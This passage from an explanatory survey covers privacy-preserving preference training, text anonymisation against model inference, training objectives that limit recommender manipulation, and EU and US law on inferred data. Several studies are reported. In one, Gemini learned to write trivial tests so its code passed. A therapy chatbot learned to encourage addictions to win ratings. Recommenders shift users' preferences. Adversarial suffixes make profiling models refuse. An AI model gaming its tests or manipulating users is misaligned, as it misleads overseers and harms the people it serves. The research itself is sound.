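The PrivDPO paper tested for leaks by having an attacker guess which answer labellers had preferred. It compared how much training improved the guesses on pairs used in training and on new pairs. With ordinary DPO, the improvement was 7 to 10 percentage points larger on the training pairs, depending on the dataset, and with PrivDPO at an epsilon of 0.5 the difference was less than one point.

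The guarantee depends on details that a developer could easily get wrong. Training can use each comparison only once, because the epsilons add up with repeated use. The models in the membership inference study of DPO had trained on each comparison three times. Developers also usually begin by training a model to imitate the preferred answers, which would reveal the choices before DPO started. PrivDPO's version of this step trains on both answers equally.

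### When the prompt is private too

The assumption that prompts are public doesn't fit users' own chats. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but those details together could identify the engineer. Hiding only which of two replies the engineer preferred would therefore give little protection.

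Their method protects the prompt, both answers and the choice together. It adds noise only to the reward model and leaves the language model unchanged. When a user asks something, the language model drafts several answers and the private reward model picks the best. Under the rule about later analysis, this causes no further loss of privacy. A pipeline that trained both models privately on the same people's data would have to divide either the data or the epsilon between them.

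The reward model is also easier to train privately. Cho and Sun keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a small final layer, which limits how much each comparison can change the result. A DPO update has no such natural limit, and capping it distorts what the model learns. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the HH-RLHF data, their approach did better than earlier differentially private methods at every epsilon tested. But drafting several answers to each question takes more computing, and the reward model can only choose among answers the original model generates.

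### Keeping the data from the company

In both of these methods, the company sees the raw data and the public sees only the trained model. For some people, who don't trust the company either, a phone can store its owner's history and run the recommender itself, so that the log never leaves the device. The phone still has to download items, however, and its requests can reveal which ones it picked. A model that learns from only one person also misses the patterns across people that collaborative filtering depends on.

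Federated learning brings those patterns back, but keeping data on the device does not guarantee privacy by itself. The attack on federated recommenders showed that the changes devices send to the shared model can still reveal which items a person used. Devices can add noise to these changes before sending them, or encrypt them so that the server can recover only their total.

Randomised response works here as well, because labellers can randomly flip some of their own answers before anyone else sees them. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) show that if each answer is true with probability $\alpha$, then $n$ noisy comparisons are roughly as informative as $(2\alpha-1)^2 n$ unaltered ones. They trained a small Llama model on 38,821 comparisons, which by this formula are equivalent to about 100 unaltered ones at an epsilon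 of 0.1, 2,300 at 0.5 and 22,500 at 2.

The model won more of its test comparisons as epsilon rose, with 53.0% at an epsilon of 0.1, 55.4% at 0.5 and 60.7% at 2. It won 53.8% before this training, and with about 2,300 test examples, only the result at an epsilon of 2 is clearly better than that. Ordinary DPO without privacy reached 70.4%, almost ten points above the best private result. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because the private models used a different algorithm, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues did not report that algorithm's score without noise, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from privacy.

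### One comparison or one person

All these epsilons apply to a single comparison, but a regular user of a chatbot may provide hundreds. Suppose someone rates 200 pairs in which one answer is conservative and the other liberal, always prefers the conservative one, and has each choice flipped with probability 1/4, which corresponds to an epsilon of ln 3. About 150 of the recorded choices will be conservative, compared with about 50 for someone who always prefers the liberal answer. Any single choice is still deniable, but the total reveals the person's politics. The epsilons add up to about 220, and a bound of $e^{220}$ is too large to offer any protection.

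Protecting the person means protecting all their choices at once. With randomised response, the 200 answers must share a total epsilon of ln 3, so each gets ln 3 divided by 200 and is true only 50.14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that, under this kind of protection and with a fixed number of users, the error grows as each person contributes more data, even though more data ought to reduce it.

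Their alternative averages each person's comparisons into a single update. It then drops people whose averages are far from the rest, and adds less noise the more closely the remaining averages agree. Averages over many comparisons vary less from person to person, so they need less noise.

Even so, the protection greatly reduced performance. In a test with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each, a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. At an epsilon of 3, its summaries beat those of the model before preference training only 39% of the time, so the training had made it worse. At an epsilon of 8 they won 63% of the time, but that setting gives a very weak privacy guarantee. A result such as PrivDPO's at an epsilon of 1 can't be compared directly with these figures, because the two don't protect the same thing. Jiang and colleagues leave the protection of whole users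 to future work.

### What differential privacy leaves open

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a trained model, but even a perfect guarantee for every contributor would not stop the model from drawing conclusions about its users. A model could place the commuter who mentioned a "hook turn" in Melbourne whether or not it had trained on the commuter's data, because it had learned about Melbourne's traffic from other people and the clue was in the commuter's own message. Similarly, a grocer can learn under a strict guarantee that tofu buyers are more often vegetarian, then apply this to a customer who joined yesterday. The guarantee also does not cover an assistant's notes about its user, which are meant to depend on that one person.

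The remaining option is to change the text before anyone reads it. This requires people to notice what it reveals, and participants in the study by Wang and Feamster identified the right attribute only 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. About two-thirds recognised when a text revealed the writer's location, but only 21% recognised when it revealed an occupation. Participants who used chatbots more did no better.

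The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites. Rescriber, a tool built to remove explicit personal details, was tested on the same task. Among the texts in which it found something to change, it prevented the inference in 24% when it used placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words.

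Most of the failed rewrites kept the clue and changed the words around it. One text mentioned that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still made the inference. ChatGPT removed the driving, which prevented it. ChatGPT did worse with a ghost story set in the Munich Residenz. It wrote "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, while a participant reduced all of it to a local ghost story.

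Paraphrasing was the most common strategy in a sample of 124 rewrites, and also the least effective. It worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting the clue, 67% for making it more general and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures can be used to rank the strategies but not to estimate how often each succeeds. The texts were invented and the participants knew what to hide, whereas people who write about their own lives have to find the clue first.

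Automatic anonymisation can make personal attributes harder to infer from text. In a method by Staab and co-authors, one language model acts as an attacker and tries to infer the attributes, another edits the text to prevent this, and the two repeat the process. Yan and colleagues give the editing model more information by marking the words that receive the most attention from a model just before it guesses, and by having the attacking model explain its reasoning step by step.

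On a set of invented comments, GPT-4o inferred 71% of attributes from the original text. When GPT-3.5 edited the comments, this fell to 39% with the older method and 28% with the newer one. With GPT-4o as the editor, both methods reduced it to about 26%, so a better editor mattered as much as better instructions. On a second set of invented comments, the newer method was again clearly more effective. It cut a Llama model's accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on income only from 51% to 41%. Accuracy on sex fell from 79% to 53%, close to the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

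This also reduces the user's privacy, because the user must send the original text to whichever company runs the editing model. If a model on the user's own device edited well enough, the user would not need to send the text.

Yan and colleagues also tried to make the attacking model refuse. Their program searches by trial and error for a string of characters to add to the end of a post, so that a model asked to profile the writer begins its reply with something like "I cannot". Together with anonymisation, this cut profiling accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. If the attacker guesses whenever the model refuses, accuracy is 13% to 16%. A Qwen model tended to carry on after refusing, so they searched for strings that led it to a wrong answer.

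The search needs the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers did not use it against GPT-4o or Gemini. Strings found on one Llama model often worked on others. But an attacker who notices the odd characters at the end of a post can remove the defence by deleting them.

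## Training goals and user controls that limit manipulation

A recommender trained under a perfect privacy guarantee could still increase engagement by changing what its users want, because the guarantee does not alter its goal. Filtering harmful conversations out of training data and labelling sponsored products each address particular tactics. Broader proposals change training so that it no longer rewards systems for changing people's preferences, or give people more control over the system's goals and what it records about them.

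### Rewarding only the next step

The simplest change is to train a system on immediate results alone. In the example of football and political commentary, such a system has no incentive to shift the viewer's taste, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the viewer's preferences. However, every part of the training process has to use this short horizon. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among many copies of a short-sighted system by their later scores can bring the incentive back.

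A short horizon also doesn't prevent accidental shifts. Feeds often include a few random videos to find out what else people like. If one video in ten is a random choice between football and commentary, the viewer will have seen three commentary clips after an average of 60 videos. Each later commentary clip brings 1.5 units, and once the system's estimates reflect this, it will switch to commentary, even though its training never rewarded planning.

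A short horizon makes some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, more attractive. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Short-sighted training can also rule out good plans, such as three weeks of dull piano lessons. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose restoring foresight through an overseer, who may be a person or a model trained on people's judgements. The overseer predicts how useful each action will be later, and training adds this approval, $A_t$, to the immediate reward $r_t$:

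$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+A_t$$

Suppose the overseer gives the first piano lesson an approval of 0.8. Added to its immediate reward of 0.5, this gives the lesson a score of 1.3, more than football's 1. If the overseer gives political commentary no approval, its score stays at 0.5, even though it has the same engagement figures as the lessons. The approval must be a prediction, because if the overseer waited to see the outcome, the system could again gain by steering it.

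In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, so it earned high rewards for programs that failed better tests. When trained with MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The method also worked in a loan-approval task and a small grid world, but none of these tasks involved a person whose preferences could change.

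A feed makes too many choices for people to judge them all, so a model would have to do most of the overseeing. The recommender could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. MONA also can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer can win approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA may miss good strategies that no overseer foresees. They did not recommend it for early 2025 systems, whose risks they considered limited.

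### Giving no credit for changed preferences

An earlier method leaves the horizon long but ignores any reward that comes from changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram of causes, in which a recommendation can affect later clicks by two routes:

```
recommendation ------------------------------> later clicks
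      |                                             ^
      +------(cut)------> viewer's preferences -----+
```

Along the upper route, a well-chosen video satisfies the viewer, who comes back for more. Along the lower one, the video changes what the viewer likes. A path-specific objective gives the system credit only for the upper route. It scores a recommendation $a$ by the clicks it would bring if the viewer's preferences $Z$ had developed as they would under some default behaviour:

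$$U(a,\,Z_{\text{default}})\quad\text{instead of}\quad U(a,\,Z_a)$$

If the default is that the viewer's tastes stay as they are, the system scores options by the original tastes, and football scores highest. Designers could instead simulate how tastes would develop under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations, or write a rule for how tastes usually drift.

Unlike the preference-shift penalty, this objective doesn't penalize changes in preferences. Krueger and colleagues stress that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them. A system with this objective therefore has no incentive to obstruct someone whose views are changing because of good arguments.

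A small test problem shows how a path-specific objective differs from ordinary training. An agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, or 1 point by a long path on which the ice cream melts. A person is blocking the short path. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river. With a path-specific objective that gives no credit for moving the person, the agent takes the long path. But if a random move knocks the person into the river, the agent then takes the short path. Similarly, a feed trained this way can adapt to a viewer whose tastes have changed for reasons unrelated to the feed, but it can also keep serving a taste that its own random clips created.

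Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests as something the recommender should not try to change, but let it earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score used to select among copies of the recommender, because that selection rewards earlier shifts in readers' interests. All three kinds of default reduced the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping, the earlier countermeasure, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

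None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender sped up the drift by showing them the same topics more often, whether or not it had an incentive to change their interests. Removing that incentive protects people only if their preferences are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. They also describe an unstable case, in which the content that interests someone most also radicalises them.

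The method also requires designers to draw the right diagram, observe people's preferences at least partly, and decide which preferences are off limits. Beyond a single step, experiments on users can't measure the required score without further assumptions, because the score describes a viewer who has watched the commentary but has the tastes of someone who hasn't. Designers can compute this score in a simulation, but for a real feed they would have to rely on a model of how people change, and the model's errors would carry over into training.

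### What people want to want

Neither method by itself distinguishes welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system has to learn what people think of their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care how their tastes change, and may welcome a taste they acquired through their own exploration but resent the same taste if a company instilled it.

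Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people for consent before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The system would have to predict how a recommendation will affect a particular person, but preference shifts have been hard to detect in experiments on live feeds, even afterwards and across thousands of people. People could more realistically consent to a broad aim, such as learning to love the piano, than to the effect of one video.

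Their other suggestion is to show people what the system has inferred. If someone's viewing suggests a taste for 1970s musicals, the system could list the films that led to that conclusion and ask whether it is right. If the person says no, the system would treat those films as an anomaly.

A system can shape these wishes too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender bound by people's meta-preferences might try to change them. They expect this to be harder, because a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But the assistant that soothed Alice's worries until she ate badly without guilt had changed that kind of wish. A designer could refuse to credit the system for changes in meta-preferences too, which would remove the incentive to change them but would not prevent accidental influence. The designer would also still have to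 decide whether Alice's earlier or later answer counts. Ashton and Franklin did not test their argument with an experiment, so it is unknown how easily a feed can change such wishes.

### Ranking by stated values

A platform can also optimise for what people say they want instead of for engagement. It can't ask about every post, so it has to generalise from a few answers or ask about broader values. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants arranged a feed for an invented person and found it more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. Its sources were also more reliable. The study deliberately excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, and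 participants didn't have to use the new feed themselves. It therefore shows that people like these can describe a better feed, but not whether they would keep using it.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) built a system that ranks posts by users' stated values. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by the dot product of the scores and weights. A post that scores 6 for caring gets 6 points for that value if the user's weight is 1, and −6 if it is −1. Matrix factorisation uses the same arithmetic, but here each number corresponds to a named value and users choose their own weights.

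The researchers reordered people's own X feeds and asked them to pick out the value-based version from an unlabelled pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In an experiment with 141 people, each feed promoted one value that the person held strongly, and participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time. Another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later picked the right feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. If people either recognised a feed or guessed, those who changed several sliders recognised theirs in only about a quarter of trials. A platform could therefore ignore most people's settings without their noticing.

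When people could adjust all 19 sliders, the new rankings had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06, where 1 means the same order). A random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so this alone doesn't show that the feeds matched people's values. Better evidence is that people could tell their feeds from randomly shuffled ones. But the experiments measured recognition and effort rather than well-being, and every post had already passed X's engagement-based selection.

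Ranking a feed by users' stated values can also narrow it, as ranking by survey answers did in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person's settings can differ from everyone else's, which would protect variety by giving users less control over their feeds.

The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues gives a better idea of what a platform might lose by changing its ranking, although the researchers, rather than users, chose the rankings. On average, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so a change to the whole platform might have larger effects.

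### Seeing and correcting the user model

An editable user model lets people correct what a system has recorded about them without having to state all their values. ChatGPT, for example, offers a summary of its memories for users to review. Such a control helps only if people use it and the system then behaves differently.

The evidence on how people use these controls is mixed. Kim and colleagues review studies in which people struggled with feed controls and barely understood how their actions affected the results. But when the film site MovieLens let users choose among recommendation algorithms, they tried several before settling on one. In the slider experiments, participants did not find the controls significantly more demanding when they could move more sliders, though some complained of too many options. They were paid to try the sliders once, so the experiments provide little evidence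 about whether they would use them again.

A user's correction can greatly change a system's behaviour if it reaches the system's notes. In the MIST benchmark, notes from Mem0 did far less harm when the user had admitted the error in the original chat. The users were invented and retracted the error in conversation, so an edit on a settings page might work differently.

Deletion is less reliable because other records can support the same conclusion without mentioning the deleted fact, as in the study by Huang and colleagues. An assistant that builds its notes from past chats could also infer the fact again, unless it records that the user rejected it. In a recommender, deleting a film from the history has no effect until the system recalculates the numbers fitted to that history.

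In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show mathematically that users can also prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less, while still benefiting from the platform. To do this, users must notice the influence and be able to stop watching, but the impulsive viewers in Kleinberg and colleagues' model often can't stop.

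### Protection, cost and evidence

| Proposal | What it protects against | Cost in usefulness | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon training | Planned shifts that pay off later | Loses good long-term plans and can favour clickbait | Simulation |
| MONA | Multi-step plans an overseer would not approve | Loses good plans the overseer can't foresee | Coding, loan and grid-world tasks, without users |
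| Path-specific objectives | Deliberate use of changed preferences | Little loss of accuracy in simulation | Simulation |
| Consent based on meta-preferences | Changes the person would reject | Interruptions, not yet measured | Not tested by Ashton and Franklin |
| Ranking by stated values | Mistaking impulsive clicks for wants | Effort, and possibly less variety | Volunteers, with their own X posts |
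| Editable user models | False or unwelcome inferences | Time, and less personalisation after deletion | Offered in ChatGPT; effect of corrections tested on invented users |

Several of these proposals could work together. For example, a feed could rank by users' stated values and also give its recommender no credit for changing those values. But a company that earns money from attention has little reason to adopt a method that reduces engagement, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often decide what to launch based on engagement.

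## What the law says about inferred data and manipulation

Where commercial incentives work against safeguards, people depend largely on the law for protection. To protect them fully, the law must cover both what a system infers about them and the use of those inferences to influence them. European and Californian privacy law already covers most inferences, at least on paper. The rules on manipulation have more gaps, and the EU is now revising its rules on both.

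### Inferences under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, including conclusions the person never supplied. The GDPR's term for drawing such conclusions is "profiling", which Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* defines as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, finances or personal preferences. This definition applies whether a recommender stores its conclusions about a user as a list of numbers or an assistant records them as written notes.

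Profiling is legal if the company has a valid ground for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. People can ask for a copy of their data, including inferences, and have errors corrected. They can also require a company to stop profiling them for direct marketing. A stricter rule covers fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects. Choosing which video to show someone next rarely has such effects.

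Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data that reveal religion or political opinions or concern health or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data without a specific exception, which for a consumer product usually means explicit consent.

In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data count as sensitive even if they can reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but it usually reveals the person's sexual orientation.

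The Court went further in later rulings. In a 2023 case about Meta, it said that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else. The protection therefore also covers a person whom a system wrongly labels as ill.

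The Court has not said how probable an inference must be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, describes the case law as covering traits that someone can infer "with a sufficient degree of likelihood". A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, while a single Like for Britney Spears is very weak evidence, but weak signals become stronger evidence when combined. A broad reading would make almost any long record of shopping or viewing sensitive, because a capable model could infer something about health or religion from it, while a narrow reading would exclude the kind of inference that Kosinski and colleagues demonstrated.

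People also can't use their rights over an inference if they don't know it exists. In a hypothetical example from an essay published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a smart home assistant detects someone's spouse coming home late every night and starts recommending insomnia supplements. The spouse never signed up, so the company has no obvious way to notify them or ask for their consent.

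### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, which would have largely undone the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that change before publication.

The published version still narrowed the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data would not necessarily have been personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. A company that stored user models under random numbers might then have argued that it could not tell whose they were. The Netflix case shows the risk in that argument, since two dated film ratings were often enough to single out a subscriber.

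Member states rejected the new definition and kept the existing one in the joint position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, this position would let developers use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to new safeguards. It would also remove the need for consent to some cookies, including those that measure a site's audience. This could matter on chatbot sites, where trackers have collected the titles of conversations, although the GDPR would still apply to those titles.

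The European Parliament has not yet agreed a position, and negotiations with the member states can't begin until it does. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed privacy amendments for its *Ranking*. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks within Parliament had paused because of a split in the EPP, Parliament's largest group. For now, the GDPR and the Court's broad reading of it still apply.

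### California and Colorado

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), as quoted in the IAPP essay, defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other data to create a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general confirmed that people can ask to see these inferences, even when the business drew them from public information. The business does not have to reveal the algorithm it used.

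A person who can see an inference may not be able to delete it. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which arguably excludes conclusions the business reached itself. A business in California may also generally use sensitive information for advertising until the consumer tells it to stop, whereas the GDPR requires explicit consent first.

Colorado is stricter about sensitive inferences, such as guessing someone's religion from location data showing a visit to a mosque. A business there must delete such inferences within hours unless the person has explicitly consented to their use.

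### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other side and restricts some kinds of influence, whatever data they use. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It bans an AI practice only if all three parts of a test are met:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
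- **Distorted behaviour.** The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies whatever technique the system uses, but has the same conditions on behaviour and harm.

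The word "purposefully" suggests that a regulator must prove intent, which is very hard for software. The Commission's 2025 guidance reduces this difficulty by covering techniques that objectively aim to undermine free choice, as well as systems that learned to manipulate in training, for instance by gaming human feedback, without anyone planning it. On that reading, the therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues, which learned to encourage addictions to win good ratings, would meet the first part of the test. However, the guidance does not bind the courts.

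Distortion is easier to show for a group than for an individual. In the sponsored-book experiment, a rough calculation suggests that nearly half of those who chose a sponsored book from the chatbot that concealed its persuasion would not have chosen one on the search page. Nobody can identify which shoppers these were, so an individual shopper would struggle to prove that their own choice was distorted.

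The harm condition excludes far more cases. A free novel that is no worse than the others does nobody significant harm, so the concealed bookseller would probably be legal under Article 5. The payday lenders in the test by Maier and colleagues are different, because the guidance includes financial harm and lists predatory financial products aimed at people in desperate circumstances as an example of a banned practice. It is less clear how the condition applies to small losses spread over many people, such as a feed that makes millions of viewers lose some sleep.

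The guidance also allows lawful persuasion and ordinary advertising. In June 2026 Parliament approved amendments to simplify the Act and ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, that store what users post and make it public. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, with no need to prove significant harm. But the ban doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so fairly few practices fall under Article 25 alone.

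The DSA bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even if the user consents. Because the DSA uses the GDPR's definition of sensitive data, the ruling in C-184/20 widens this ban too.

Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The very largest must offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling, as Inside Privacy notes. Users have to find this option and choose it, and it can't undo the earlier effects of the user model. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

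The Commission has begun to enforce the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts the company had verified. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender. Anyone with an account can observe these features, but it would be much harder to prove that a platform had used a private conclusion about a user against them.

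The DSA may not cover chatbots at all in this respect, since a private conversation with an assistant isn't published to anyone.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would close part of this gap. Its explanatory memorandum lists online profiling among the act's targets, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". The act would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which already bans misleading and aggressive selling.

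According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed act would extend the bans on manipulative interfaces (Article 10) and on advertising based on sensitive data (Article 12) to every business that deals with consumers online. Both bans would therefore apply to a company that sells through a chatbot. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

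The option preferred in the Commission's own impact assessment would have banned personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 of the proposal covers only sensitive data and minors. Loneliness and debt are not sensitive categories, so an advertiser could still target people who are lonely or in debt unless another rule applied.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act has a new definition of a vulnerable consumer. Under it, vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability, but those circumstances must be grave enough to impair the person's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the inclusion of personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that ordinary tiredness, loneliness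 or money worries can change how people respond to sales pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses from behaviour.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, mainly objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. The proposal recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58% of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that this became an argument against privacy law.

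The proposal says that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. This less visible change could prove important, because consumer law would then clearly apply to a feed that manipulates people into watching for longer, even if they never buy anything.

None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. The law would apply a year after it enters into force, and would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable accompanying the comments by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*.

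### An inferred pregnancy and a sponsored product

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about nausea, and a few days later asks whether she should give up coffee. The assistant infers that she is probably pregnant. A vitamin company pays the assistant's provider, so the assistant recommends that company's expensive tablets and mentions drawbacks only for the cheaper ones, without disclosing the payment.

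| Law | The inference | The steering |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Health data, so the provider needs explicit consent | Advertising is a separate purpose and needs its own consent |
| California's CCPA | She can ask to see it and limit its use | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Not covered | Probably legal unless significant harm is likely |
| DSA | Bans its use for advertising, if the assistant is a platform | Bans manipulative interfaces, on the same condition |
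| Current EU consumer law | Not covered | Hiding the payment is illegal |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Bans its use for advertising by any business | Bans manipulative interfaces for any business |

In the EU, the provider is probably already breaking the law, both by using health data without consent and by hiding the payment. The woman would have trouble finding out. She could request a copy of the note if the assistant had saved "probably pregnant", but there may be no record if it made the guess only while writing its reply. She is also unlikely to suspect anything, since few shoppers noticed a bias when the bookselling chatbot concealed its persuasion.

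The provider's best defence is that it never profiled her. If she had asked which prenatal vitamins to buy, an advertisement for vitamins would match her question, and the provider would not need to evaluate her. The defence is much less convincing when she mentioned only nausea and coffee. OpenAI says that it matches advertisements to the current conversation, so much chatbot advertising may depend on how regulators distinguish matching a conversation from profiling a person.

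Under the AI Act, the outcome depends on the product. Paying too much for vitamins is unlikely to count as significant harm, but taking a supplement that is dangerous in pregnancy could. Pregnancy also doesn't clearly fit the Act's list of vulnerabilities.

The Digital Fairness Act would add a further duty if the assistant could buy the tablets itself. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, highlights Article 26(4)(b). If a provider is paid for proposing a contract, its software would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told it to buy things without asking. An assistant funded by subscriptions rather than commissions could follow her instruction and buy without asking.

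This would prevent a purchase she knew nothing about, but it might not change what she buys. In the book experiment, most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. An assistant that recommends tablets but leaves the buying to her would not have this duty.

### Limits on inference or proof of harm

Some critics want the law to restrict inference itself. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that rights to see, correct and delete data were designed for separate records, whereas a language model's ability to make inferences is spread throughout the model. Deleting a record doesn't remove that ability. He proposes that the law cover inferred data, that companies audit what their models can infer from ordinary conversations, and that they publish impact assessments subject to independent review.

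The audits would find that almost every capable model can infer sensitive traits. Models draw inferences from general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns, and it is hard to see how a model could keep that knowledge but lose the ability to use it as a clue. An audit would be more informative if it tested what a product does with the inferences, such as whether a user's illness changes which goods it recommends.

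The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants to limit the collection of data for profiling. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) calls for a ban on charging people extra to avoid tracking, and for companies to respect automatic privacy signals from browsers and phones. People could set such a signal once instead of repeatedly answering cookie banners. The signal would do little to limit what an assistant learns, though, because users tell the assistant the revealing facts themselves.

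*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, makes the opposite case. It argues that because people's attention is limited, they gain control when a system narrows down millions of products and videos for them, and that they can still ignore a recommendation or search for something else. It also argues that past fears were exaggerated. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shops "spy chips", yet similar tags ended up in hotel keycards and toll systems without the mass surveillance the campaigners had predicted.

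ITIF also blames the GDPR for reducing venture capital investment in European start-ups and for strengthening large platforms, which can more easily afford to comply. It wants regulators to act on demonstrable harm rather than on what a technology could do, and to treat everyday conveniences more leniently than practices that involve manipulation. It supports transparency and controls that let users edit or delete what an assistant remembers.

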